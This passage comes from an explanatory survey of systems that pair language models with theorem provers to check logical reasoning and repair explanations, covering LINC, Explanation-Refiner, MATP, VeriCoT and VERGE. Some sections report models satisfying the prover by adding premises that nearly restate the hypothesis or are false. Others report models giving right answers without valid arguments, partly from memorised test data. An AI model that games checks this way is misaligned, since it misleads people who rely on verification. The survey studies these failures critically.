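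On ProofWriter, LINC reached 96.4% with GPT-3.5 and 98.3% with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 26 points higher with LINC than with chain of thought. Even StarCoder+ with LINC beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by 10 points.

ProofWriter problems have about 19 premises on average, compared with five in FOLIO, and some need five steps of reasoning. When a proof needed more than one step, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought did no better than guessing. With LINC it was nearly perfect at every proof length, because the model only has to translate each sentence and Prover9 finds the proof. The sentences are short and computer-generated, so they are easy to translate.

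A prover therefore helped most when the reasoning was long and the language simple. Most arguments that people want to check are written in language at least as difficult as FOLIO's. Olausson and colleagues expect translation to become even harder when premises are spread through longer paragraphs, where the same information can be expressed in logic in many ways and readers have to infer much of it.

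### Why Harry is not smarter

One of LINC's failures on FOLIO shows how a good argument can come back as "uncertain". The premises say that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry read the book "Walden" by Henry Thoreau. The claim is that Harry is smarter than before, and the right answer is "true". Leaving out a premise that plays no part, GPT-4's translation was:

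- ∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, knowledge))
- ∀x (Gains(x, knowledge) → Smarter(x))
- Reads(harry, walden)
- Claim: Smarter(harry)

The search for a contradiction goes as follows.

1. ¬Smarter(harry) (the claim, negated)
2. ¬Gains(harry, knowledge) (from 1 and the second premise)
3. ¬Person(harry) ∨ ¬Book(walden) (from 2 and the other two premises)

The third line means that Harry is not a person or "Walden" is not a book. Nothing in the formulas rules this out, so there is no contradiction and no proof that Harry is smarter. Harry is a parrot in one countermodel, and a person in another where "Walden" is a poster. The formulas don't entail that Harry isn't smarter either, so Prover9's verdict is "uncertain".

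The proof lacks two facts. The first is that Harry is a person, which no premise states because readers take it for granted. It is a harmless bridging premise. The second is that "Walden" is a book, which is in the text, but the translation omitted it. Adding only Person(harry) would leave ¬Book(walden), and the proof would still fail. It succeeds when both facts are added.

### The mistakes of LINC and of chain of thought

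Olausson and colleagues examined GPT-4's errors on FOLIO with each method. LINC's errors came from translation and were of three main kinds.

- **Missing background.** The formulas leave out something too obvious to state, such as that Harry is a person.
- **Lost information.** The formulas leave out something the text does state. One translation turned a description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician. Prover9 then had no way to conclude that he was German.
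- **Malformed formulas.** Most often, one symbol has two incompatible roles. In one translation, Summer was both a property of a year and a thing that students love.

Outright mistranslations were rare with GPT-4, though GPT-3.5 made some. Syntax errors were a bigger problem for GPT-3.5. *LOGICPO* (2025) reports a manual count for GPT-3.5 on FOLIO, with 36 syntax errors and 35 cases of missing background or lost information in LINC's output, compared with 84 and 38 in Logic-LM's.

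With chain of thought, the errors were in the reasoning, and sometimes the answer did not match the argument. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered "false" when it should have answered "uncertain".

GPT-4 also made invalid inferences. In one problem, international students with an F1 visa need to apply for one of two permits if they want to work, and Mike, an international student, needs to apply for one of these permits. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, which is the same fallacy as in the reversed argument about Ann's promise. Prover9 would not make this inference from a correct translation.

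In other cases, GPT-4 failed to find a proof that existed. One puzzle asks whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707. If it were, it would be a plane. In the puzzle, all planes are empty and nothing empty can carry several passengers. Every airline can carry several passengers, so Greyhound would not be an airline. By another premise, if Greyhound is not an airline, there are no Greyhound planes. This contradicts the assumption, so the claim is false. A resolution prover would start by assuming the claim, but none of GPT-4's ten attempts did.

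LINC and chain of thought fail for different reasons, so they usually fail on different questions. Of the 182 FOLIO questions, GPT-4 got 29 wrong only with LINC, 24 wrong only with chain of thought and 21 wrong with both. Of those 21 questions, 16 were ambiguous or faulty. At least one method was right on 161 questions, or 88%. A system could reach that score only if it could identify the right method for each question, but even without such a system, a disagreement between the methods shows a reader which answers to check.

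### A proof and the lack of one

With GPT-4 on FOLIO, LINC had higher precision but lower recall than chain of thought for "true" and "false" verdicts. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was correct 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But of the questions whose correct answer was "true" or "false", LINC got 60% right and chain of thought got 75%.

Olausson and colleagues explain this by noting that translations often lose information but rarely add anything false. A lost fact can break a proof, which turns "true" into "uncertain", but it seldom creates a proof of something that doesn't follow. LINC answered "uncertain" on 57% of the questions, compared with 41% for chain of thought. The published figures imply that only about 60% of LINC's "uncertain" answers were correct.

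A proof therefore deserves much more confidence than a failure to find one. When LINC finds no proof, the argument may be invalid, or it may be like the one about Harry. Even a proof is not conclusive, since 7% of the "true" and "false" verdicts were wrong by FOLIO's official labels.

The way researchers score these systems hides some failures. Jiang and colleagues point out that the prover usually can't prove anything from a bad translation, so the system answers "unknown" and gets credit whenever that is the correct answer. "Unknown" is correct for a third of the ProofWriter questions that Pan and colleagues used, so a system whose formulas ran but had nothing to do with the text would score about 33%.

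### SatLM and LeanReasoner

SatLM, by Ye and colleagues, uses Z3 for every kind of problem. The model writes the constraints in Python-like code, with the original English as comments. Using code-davinci-002, an older model, SatLM scored 99.7% on ProofWriter, compared with 80.1% for chain of thought with the same model.

SatLM gets more information from the solver than Logic-LM does. If the solver finds that the constraints contradict each other or allow more than one answer, the translation is probably wrong, and SatLM can decline to answer. On the word problems with several equations, SatLM answered 90% of the questions and got 77% of those right. When the same model wrote an ordinary program to compute the answer, it answered 96% and got 45% of those right. On questions about family relationships, SatLM answered 76% and got 90% of those right.

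This check would catch the mistake about the golfers, because the wrong constraint leaves both Amy and Rob as possible third-place finishers. But it depends on knowing that a puzzle has exactly one solution. We can't assume this of an argument in ordinary prose, because its premises may really leave a question open.

LeanReasoner, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the proof assistant Lean. GPT-4 translates the premises and writes two theorems, one stating the claim and the other its negation. A smaller model, trained on mathematical proofs and on about 130 proofs for this task, suggests proof steps, and Lean checks each one. The proof search stops after three minutes. LeanReasoner scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, compared with about 79% for Logic-LM on the same questions. It scored 82.6% on FOLIO.

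Jiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write the Lean proofs itself. On a sample of ProofWriter questions, it chose the right answer 80% of the time, but only 15% of its proofs passed Lean's check. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a question whose answer is "unknown" has no proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect another cause is that GPT-4's training data included some of the test data, so it partly memorized the answers. The model often gave a correct answer without a valid argument for it, which can't be seen from a score based on answers alone.

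## How does a prover help to repair a faulty explanation?

A correct answer can come with a bad argument, so some researchers test the argument itself. They take a premise, a hypothesis that an ordinary reader would infer from it, and one or more sentences that explain the inference. The explanation is valid if it and the premise together entail the hypothesis.

Suppose the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background" and the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument". The premise alone doesn't entail the hypothesis, because nothing in logic connects violins with instruments. The explanation "A violin is an instrument" supplies that connection.

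### Human explanations often fail the test

Researchers mostly use three collections of explanations. In e-SNLI, crowd workers explained why one short sentence follows from another, usually in a single sentence. QASC has multiple-choice science questions, each explained by two facts from a fixed set. WorldTree also has science questions, but its explanations average six sentences and its makers did not use crowd workers. Researchers turn a multiple-choice question into a hypothesis by combining it with the correct answer.

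For *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) sampled 100 explanations from each collection, translated explanations into first-order logic by hand and judged whether the hypothesis followed. On average, 58% were invalid: 37% in e-SNLI, 61% in WorldTree and 75% in QASC. These figures are rough, because two annotators agreed on an explanation's category 72% of the time, and the published percentages match counts out of about 50 explanations per collection, not 100.

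The most common fault, found in 26% of the explanations, was the lack of a plausible premise. One WorldTree question asks which trait of a bean plant is unaffected by changes in the environment, and the answer is the type of seed. The explanation includes the facts that seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. These facts don't rule out that the environment affects inherited characteristics too. Even when Valentino and colleagues charitably read the last fact to mean that the environment affects only acquired characteristics, the argument still needed the premise that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment.

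Another 11% of the explanations contained a plain logical error. In QASC, for example, the explanation for the claim that chordates belong to the vertebrates is that both have a closed circulatory system. Earthworms have one too, so by the same reasoning they would be vertebrates. In the remaining 20%, the annotators found neither a simple error nor an obvious premise that would repair the argument.

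### Explanation-Refiner step by step

Explanation-Refiner automates this test and rewrites the explanations that fail it. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, which followed an earlier one that repaired explanations of ethical judgements.

A language model first picks out the verbs and then writes the formulas. As in Bos's system, each verb becomes an event, and separate predicates record who acts (the agent) and who or what undergoes the action (the patient). Linguists call this neo-Davidsonian event semantics, after the philosopher Donald Davidson. The sentences about the violin become:

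- Explanation: ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))
- Premise: Woman(x) ∧ Smiling(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y) ∧ Background(z) ∧ Turquoise(z) ∧ InFrontOf(x, z)
- Hypothesis: ∃x ∃y ∃e (Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y))

In the premise, x, y, z and e stand for a particular woman, violin, background and event. The word "and" joins the details, so a prover can drop the smile and the background and keep the rest. It could not separate details that were combined in a single predicate such as PlaysViolinOutFront, or NaziGermanPolitician in one of LINC's translations.

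The model then writes an Isabelle/HOL theory, a file in which each explanatory sentence is an axiom and the theorem to prove is that the premise implies the hypothesis. Isabelle checks the file for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or a predicate that applies to an event in one line and to an object in another. As in Logic-LM, the model uses the error messages to correct the file, in up to three attempts.

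Next, the model sketches an argument in English, notes which explanatory sentences it needs, and turns the sketch into formal proof steps. The proof for the violin has three:

1. From the premise, x is a woman, y is a violin, and x is playing y.
2. From step 1 and the explanation, y is an instrument.
3. So there is a woman who is playing an instrument.

Isabelle checks each step with an automatic method called "blast". All three succeed, so this explanation needs no repair.

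When a step fails or Isabelle runs out of time, the system takes the first error and removes any explanatory sentences the proof did not need. It then gives the model the failed step, the error message and the English sketch. The model rewrites the explanation, and the process repeats with a new translation, for up to ten rounds.

### Two repairs

In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a woman perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book". The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. The first revision replaced this with two general statements, that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. The proof still failed because nothing connected perusing an album with being "with" a book. The second revision added that a woman perusing a photo album is with a book, and Isabelle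 accepted the proof.

Another item did not really need a repair. The premise describes a male bartender dressed in all black, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The explanation, "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black", became a formula meaning that someone is a bartender, a person and in black. The hypothesis follows from that formula alone. But the model tried to prove that the bartender in the premise was a person. The formula doesn't establish this, since it may be about a different bartender, so Isabelle rejected the step and the system recorded the explanation as invalid.

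The model's next version had a general rule about people "wearing" black, while the premise described a bartender "dressed" in black. The translation produced unrelated predicates for the two words, so the proof failed again. The proof succeeded when the model used "dressed" in both places. So Explanation-Refiner rejects an explanation when the model's own proof fails, which can happen even when the explanation is valid.

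### How much did Explanation-Refiner improve?

Quan and colleagues used Valentino and colleagues' sampling method to choose 100 items from each collection, then tested five models on them. GPT-4 did best. The table compares its results with the share of explanations that Valentino and colleagues judged valid by hand.

| Share of explanations | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, as judged by hand | 63% | 25% | 39% |
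| Proved before any repair (GPT-4) | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Proved after up to ten rounds (GPT-4) | 84% | 55% | 37% |

Before any repair, the system proved far fewer explanations than people had judged valid. On WorldTree, it proved 2%, while people had judged 39% valid. The items may have differed, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Many of the explanations that failed at first were probably valid and failed because of errors in the translation or the proof. Quan and colleagues also found that low initial scores often came from syntax errors. Some of the rise from 36% to 84% therefore probably reflects better formulas and proofs for explanations that had no logical gap.

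An experiment by Quan and colleagues supports this. GPT-4 did the translation, while each weaker model still planned the proofs and revised the explanations. On e-SNLI, the share of explanations that Llama2-70b successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%, so most of its earlier failures there came from translation. GPT-3.5 was already a better translator and gained much less, from 44% to 48% on QASC and from 29% to 34% on WorldTree.

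The need for translation also helps explain the low scores on WorldTree, where explanations average six sentences and can have up to 16. If a model had a 90% chance of translating each sentence well, and its errors were independent, it would translate all six well only 53% of the time.

### What Faithful-Refiner changed

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful-Refiner, which keeps the same loop but adds several steps and changes the translation and the proof search.

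Before writing any formulas, the model parses each sentence to identify its subject, verb and object. For example, it parses "The father and son kicked the ball" as one event with two agents (the father and the son) and one patient (the ball).

In the quantifier check, the model uses its own knowledge of the world, not the prover, to judge each "for all" and "there exists". The prompt's example is "Many consumers feed at more than one trophic level", which means that many animals eat at several levels of the food chain. A translation with ∀x would apply this to every consumer, so the correction uses ∃x, meaning "some", which is weaker than "many" but true.

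To test whether the formulas are consistent, the system replaces the hypothesis with "False" and uses Isabelle to try to prove it. A proof of "False" means that the formulas contradict each other, and the model then has to revise the axioms.

Suppose an explanation includes "All birds fly", "Penguins are birds" and "Penguins do not fly". These sentences could all be true in a world without penguins, so they don't contradict each other. But once the premise mentions a penguin, a prover can derive "False", because that penguin would both fly and not fly. Nutcracker ran a similar check on its texts. Such checks find only contradictions, so they can miss false axioms. For example, they would miss the one that repaired the reversed argument about Ann.

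Faithful-Refiner first passes the whole theorem to Sledgehammer. If Sledgehammer finds a proof, the model doesn't have to write any proof steps. This would have prevented the first failure with the bartender.

Sledgehammer's proof also lists the axioms it used, and the system discards the rest. For example, one QASC hypothesis is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. The original explanation was that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. The model added two sentences, but the proof used only the original statement about the envelope and one of the new sentences, which states that an envelope is a type of coating.

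**Derived implications.** If Sledgehammer finds no proof, the model lists the "if … then" relations in the explanation, and SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, works out what else follows. For example, if rain makes the grass wet, and children can't play outside when the grass is wet, SymPy derives that they can't play outside when it rains. The model uses these results to sketch a proof, and Sledgehammer tries to prove each step. The model receives the first step that fails, and the reasoning behind it, as feedback.

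### Better scores with fewer model calls

Of the four models that Quan and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 gave the best results. They again used 100 items from each collection.

| DeepSeek-V3 | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, before repair | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| Explanation-Refiner, after repair | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| Explanation-Refiner, model calls per repair | 27.7 | 36.0 | 42.6 |
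| Faithful-Refiner, before repair | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| Faithful-Refiner, after repair | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Faithful-Refiner, model calls per repair | 9.5 | 20.2 | 25.3 |

The improvement is large, though Explanation-Refiner did worse in this comparison than in its own paper. It scored 84%, 55% and 37% on the three collections with GPT-4 in that paper, but 71%, 26% and 13% here with the newer GPT-4o. Faithful-Refiner's best scores are still higher than the original results on all three. With 100 items, a score of 73% is consistent with a true rate between about 64% and 81%.

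Quan and colleagues also removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. These are DeepSeek-V3's scores after repair:

| Component removed | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Derived implications | 89% | 77% | 58% |
| Detailed feedback | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Syntax repair | 77% | 68% | 46% |
| Quantifier check | 96% | 93% | 70% |

When the feedback included only whether the proof had succeeded, and not which step had failed, GPT-4o's score on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%. Identifying the failed step helps most when an explanation has many sentences, because it shows the model where the gap is.

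Removing the quantifier check barely changed the scores but made the translations worse. Human reviewers found quantifier errors in 35% of the QASC theories that DeepSeek-V3 wrote without the check. They found such errors in 15% of the theories from a version that had the check but lacked syntax repair. A wrong quantifier often doesn't stop a proof, and a "for all" that should be "there exists" can make one easier because it gives the prover a stronger axiom. The success rate therefore doesn't measure whether the formulas match the English.

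The verdicts can also vary from run to run. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which reuses the method to test inferences about agents' intentions, reports that the prover may accept a theory in one run and reject it or report a syntax error in another. That system therefore takes a majority vote across runs. But one proof checked by Isabelle is enough to show that the formulas entail the hypothesis, so a vote could in principle overrule a correct proof.

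### Does the loop repair the reasoning or only the proof?

The main objection to this method is that it encourages the model to add whatever makes the proof succeed. Adding "if the premise is true, then the hypothesis is true" makes any explanation valid, so the prover will accept it however absurd the hypothesis. The sentence that completed the photo album explanation is close to this, because it goes almost directly from the premise to the hypothesis.

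Quan and colleagues had people rate explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had repaired with Explanation-Refiner. The raters judged whether the sentences were true and whether an explanation was trivial, meaning that it only repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis. They found no false sentences in the e-SNLI and WorldTree explanations. In QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's repaired explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained something false, or one explanation for each model. Most such errors were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes.

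The raters found no trivial explanations in e-SNLI and a few elsewhere, mostly in WorldTree. These results count against the objection, at least for simple facts that the model usually gets right. But the raters' standard may have been lenient, because if they saw the photo album repair, they didn't consider it trivial.

The tests also made it easy for the models to succeed with true premises. The collections labelled the hypotheses as correct, so there was usually a true explanation to find. If a hypothesis is false, any valid argument for it has at least one false premise, so the loop can succeed only with a false premise or a mistranslation.

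The official answer to the QASC question about chordates, for example, is wrong. Some chordates are not vertebrates, so no set of true sentences can entail that all of them are. A model could still satisfy the prover by adding the false premise that every animal with a closed circulatory system is a vertebrate. Someone who checks an AI-written argument usually doesn't know in advance whether the conclusion is true, so a more relevant test would give the loop wrong answers and count how often it produced a proof.

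One response is to judge the explanation in other ways as well. *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that combines "hard" critiques by a prover with "soft" critiques that give a score. One soft critique, parsimony, counts the concepts in an explanation that are absent from the original problem. Another, coherence, uses a trained model to estimate how strongly the parts of each "if … then" statement are connected. A third measures uncertainty from words such as "probably" and "might".

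PEIRCE's experiments used the soft critiques to choose between rival explanations for 20 questions about cause and effect, such as whether a bird chased by a cat flew away or caught a worm. The repair experiments used the prover alone.

Some of those repairs were useful. The original explanation for the claim that a crying infant is an unhappy baby was only that a crying infant is unhappy, and GPT-4o added that an infant is a type of baby. A medical example is less convincing. The hypothesis was that the protein BRCA2 takes part in repairing a certain kind of DNA break through a process called homologous recombination repair. The original explanation already included the statements that BRCA2 takes part in this process and that the process repairs such breaks. Isabelle accepted it only after the model added that BRCA2's part in the process contributes to repairing such breaks, which is nearly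 the hypothesis.

The parsimony score would not penalise this, because a sentence that restates the hypothesis introduces no new concepts. It would rate the restatement above an informative premise that introduced one.

### When the English is true and the formula is false

Ratings of the English sentences also miss errors in the formulas. One of Faithful-Refiner's successful repairs on WorldTree concerns the hypothesis that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The model sensibly added that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire. The explanation also includes the statement "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment", which is true. Its formula was:

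∀x ∀y ∀z (NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → ∃e (Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)))

This means that if there is any natural disaster, every animal leaves every environment. The formula omits the word "can" from the original sentence, and it doesn't require the animal to live in that environment or the disaster to happen there. The formula for the hypothesis also omits the causal claim. It requires only that the deer dies or leaves the woodland, not that the fire causes this. The proof is valid, but it uses an absurd axiom to prove something other than the hypothesis.

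A richer logic might preserve some of what the translation lost. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) keeps the loop with Isabelle but lets the user choose the logic. A user could in principle pick one with a possibility operator to represent "can", though the model would still have to use the operator correctly.

More recent results suggest that unfaithful formulas are common. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) compares several ways of producing and refining formalizations, and measures how often the prover accepts them and how often they match the original meaning. On e-SNLI, the highest acceptance rate was 99.7%, but no method's formalizations were faithful more than 66.3% of the time. So for the method with the highest acceptance rate, at least a third of the accepted formalizations did not match the English.

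## Can a model's own reasoning be checked step by step?

Logic-LM and LINC use a prover to answer the question. Other systems let the language model answer and use the prover to check each step of the model's written reasoning.

### A right answer with a bad step

Suppose a model receives three premises and has to say whether Daisy can feel pain.

- Every cow is a mammal: ∀x (Cow(x) → Mammal(x))
- Every mammal can feel pain: ∀x (Mammal(x) → Pain(x))
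- Daisy is a cow: Cow(daisy)

The model answers "yes" and gives this reasoning:

1. Daisy is a mammal: Mammal(daisy)
2. Only mammals can feel pain: ∀x (Pain(x) → Mammal(x))
3. So Daisy can feel pain: Pain(daisy)

The answer is right, but step 2 reverses the second premise. A checker can run the prover on each step as it would on any other claim. The prover returns "proved" for steps 1 and 3, because the premises entail both. It returns "neither" for step 2, because that step is false in a situation that also contains a hen that feels pain, and true in one where Daisy is the only animal.

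This checker compares each step with the premises, so it doesn't detect a second fault, which is that steps 1 and 2 don't entail step 3. If Daisy were a mammal that felt no pain, steps 1 and 2 would be true but step 3 would be false. A checker that tested step 3 only against the earlier steps would detect this, but it would also reject good reasoning that relies on a premise without repeating it.

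If the model replaces step 2 with "Every mammal can feel pain", all three steps pass. But that premise is false, because people are mammals and some are born unable to feel pain. The prover would also give the same result if Daisy were really a goat.

### How MATP tests each step

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built MATP, a system that compares each step with the premises in this way. It works on problems whose known answer is "true" or "false". The model under test writes its reasoning and then its answer. MATP splits the reasoning into sentences and drops the hedged ones, such as "Wren is not necessarily a gorpus". GPT-4o translates the premises, the steps and the claim together, which makes it more likely to use the same predicate for the same word.

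The prover Vampire first tests the claim itself. If the formulas don't run, or the verdict differs from the known answer, GPT-4o translates everything again, for up to three attempts in total. Vampire then labels each step true if it proves it, false if it disproves it, and unknown if it does neither.

Finally, MATP checks whether the steps contain a proof. It goes through the correct steps in order and keeps each one that doesn't already follow from those it has kept. It then tests whether the kept steps entail the right verdict on the claim without using the premises. MATP uses the results to sort the reasoning into six classes. A "bad" step is one that Vampire labelled false or unknown.

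| Class | Answer | Steps | Proof within the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | All correct | Yes |
| T2 | Right | Some bad | Yes |
| T3 | Right | All correct | No |
| T4 | Right | Some bad | No |
| F1 | Wrong | All correct | Not used |
| F2 | Wrong | Some bad | Not used |

In a T3 case, the claim was "Fiona is not big", but GPT-3.5 argued that Anne is big and happened to give the right answer. In an F1 case, GPT-4o correctly worked out that Bob is white but then answered as if he were not.

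The reasoning about Daisy shows a weakness in MATP's search for a proof. MATP would keep steps 1 and 3, which trivially entail the conclusion because step 3 is the conclusion. The published algorithm does not exclude steps that merely state the conclusion, so it would classify this reasoning as T2, as if it were sound apart from a stray error.

### How well does MATP find bad steps?

Zheng and colleagues took 1,083 problems from ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA-OOD, a later version of PrOntoQA. Ten models answered each problem, producing 10,830 pieces of reasoning. The researchers labelled the steps in 600 of these by hand, then compared MATP with two language models that judged the steps without a prover.

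Their measure is macro F1, the plain average of the scores for the three labels. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the checker misses steps that deserve the label or gives the label to steps that don't.

| Checker | ProntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

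MATP's average lead is more than 42 points, but macro F1 probably exaggerates it, because a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 140 steps are all correct and a judge labels 139 of them "true" and one "unknown". As macro F1 is usually computed, the judge scores 99.6 for "true" and 0 for "unknown", an average of 49.8. GPT-4o scored 49.8 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about ProntoQA-OOD, and half of its ten scores on that test set lie between 49 and 50, so it may have labelled nearly all of those steps correctly. The same effect could explain why MATP's score fell to 52.2 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about ProofWriter.

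A second experiment gives a clearer comparison. Zheng and colleagues took 200 correct pieces of reasoning from ProntoQA-OOD and damaged three quarters of them by inserting a false step, removing key steps or both. MATP classified 99% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%. MATP took about 9 seconds per problem and DeepSeek-R1 took 96. So the prover helped, at least with simple computer-generated sentences, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was only 9 points.

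### When the analysis fails

MATP did not complete its check on 1.0% of the cases from ProntoQA-OOD, 1.2% of those from ProofWriter and 31.9% of those from FOLIO, where the English is more natural. On FOLIO, 96% of the translations ran, but Vampire's verdict on the claim matched the known answer for only 71% of the translations that ran. Wrong verdicts therefore account for about 28 of the 32 percentage points of incomplete FOLIO cases.

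MATP caught these failures only because it had the answers. Someone who checks an argument without knowing whether the conclusion follows would have received a complete report in each case, with a label on every step. (Not every mismatch was MATP's fault, since Zheng and colleagues traced some to errors in FOLIO's own labels.)

Showing GPT-4o its failed translation did not help. When MATP analysed GPT-4o's reasoning, it failed on 118 of the 355 FOLIO problems with this feedback and 116 without it. A correct verdict on the claim doesn't guarantee that the steps are translated well, and one mistranslated step about pet dogs moved sound reasoning from T1 to T2.

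### Do reasoning models write better arguments?

Five of the ten models were general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The other five, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On ProntoQA-OOD, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the reasoning models wrote more coherent logic. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was in T1. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a proof in its steps.

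Some of this difference may come from writing style. MATP lets the proof use a premise only if the model has repeated it, so a model that skips an obvious premise can end up in T3 even if its reasoning is good. This favors models that write everything out. On FOLIO, more of every model's reasoning fell into T2 and T4, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to their own tool and partly to background knowledge missing from the premises. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

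### Where do the premises come from?

MATP labels a step "unknown" if it depends on background knowledge that isn't in the premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply that knowledge and record where it came from.

VeriCoT keeps a growing list of accepted statements. It translates each step and uses Z3 to test whether the list contradicts or entails it. If the list does neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, from a source document or from common sense. The system drops any that conflict with the list and tests whether the step now follows. A step that fails gets one of three labels:

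- "contradiction", if the list rules it out
- "ungrounded", if no suitable premises support it
- "untranslatable", if the system cannot express it in logic

In one example, a model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father. The model's step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With that premise, the step passes the check.

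If the model had written "at most 15", it would still have given the right answer. Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction in that case. But the added premise sets only an upper limit, and an age of 14 satisfies both statements. By their own definitions, the step should be labeled "ungrounded". A contradiction would require another premise, such as that Charlie is at least 17.

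VeriCoT was tested on reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, BioASQ contains biomedical questions and SARA contains questions about tax law. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that passed | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Passed when VeriCoT could not add premises | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Right answers when the reasoning passed | 94% | 84% | 87% |
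| Right answers when the reasoning failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Most of the reasoning that passed relied on added premises, so their quality matters a great deal. A language model judged 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable on BioASQ but only 84% on SARA. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee correct premises or translations.

The "precision" figures in the third row measure whether the answers were right, not whether the reasoning was valid. On BioASQ, an answer was almost as likely to be right when the reasoning failed the check as when it passed. A failed check there is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, though it identifies which step lacks support.

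When Claude revised its reasoning using VeriCoT's feedback, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but Claude's accuracy changed by less than two points on each test set and fell on ProofWriter. The checks were more useful for choosing training data. A small model's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 47.5% to 51.1% after training on reasoning that had passed, while training on randomly chosen reasoning left it at 47.3%.

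### Which claims should go to a solver?

Some claims are too vague to express as a formula. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into single claims and has a language model sort them. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3, which classifies each one as entailed, contradictory, possible (consistent with the context but not entailed) or unknown. Claims that are vague, probabilistic or a matter of common sense go to a panel of language models, which vote. The panel also handles any claim on which Z3 fails because of a syntax error or a timeout.

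When claims conflict, VERGE computes a minimal correction subset, which is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, where removing only some of them would not be enough. Suppose three talks must be on different days, and an answer puts Ana's talk on Monday, Ben's on Monday and Cara's on Tuesday. Removing either Ana's claim or Ben's restores consistency. The solver can show that the claim about Cara isn't part of the conflict, but it can't determine which of the other two is wrong. The model receives one of these subsets as feedback and rewrites its answer.

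Each claim also gets a score: 1 if Z3 proves it, 0.9 if the panel supports it, 0.7 if it is merely possible and 0 if it contradicts the context. VERGE accepts an answer that scores at least 0.75 overall and has no conflicts between its claims. An answer can pass without any proofs if the panel supports all its claims, since their average is 0.9. An answer with one proved claim and one merely possible claim fails, because a penalty for uneven scores lowers its overall score to about 0.70.

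Singh and colleagues report that VERGE improved the open model GPT-OSS-120B's results by an average of 18.7% over answering in a single pass. But some of the starting scores look too low. The model scored only 32% on FOLIO with chain of thought, about what guessing among three answers would give, yet it scored 88% on the law school puzzles in AR-LSAT. VERGE raised these scores to 85% and 92%, and the smaller gain on AR-LSAT is probably a better guide to how much it helps.

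The correction subsets seem to help. Without them, scores fell by 0.4 to 15 points, depending on the model and test set. But these scores count right answers, so they don't show how often VERGE identified the claim at fault.

Two later systems also try to locate errors precisely. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that checks the steps in order and backtracks at the first failure, so that a mistake doesn't spread to later steps. *VeryTrace* (2026) presents a language for writing reasoning steps so that a program can check them where possible.

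### Checking steps in mathematics

In mathematics, the premises of a step are often clear from the line before. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn each step of a solution into a small theorem for Lean. For example, if a step rearranges an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the goal. A language model trained to write Lean proofs then tries to prove the theorem.

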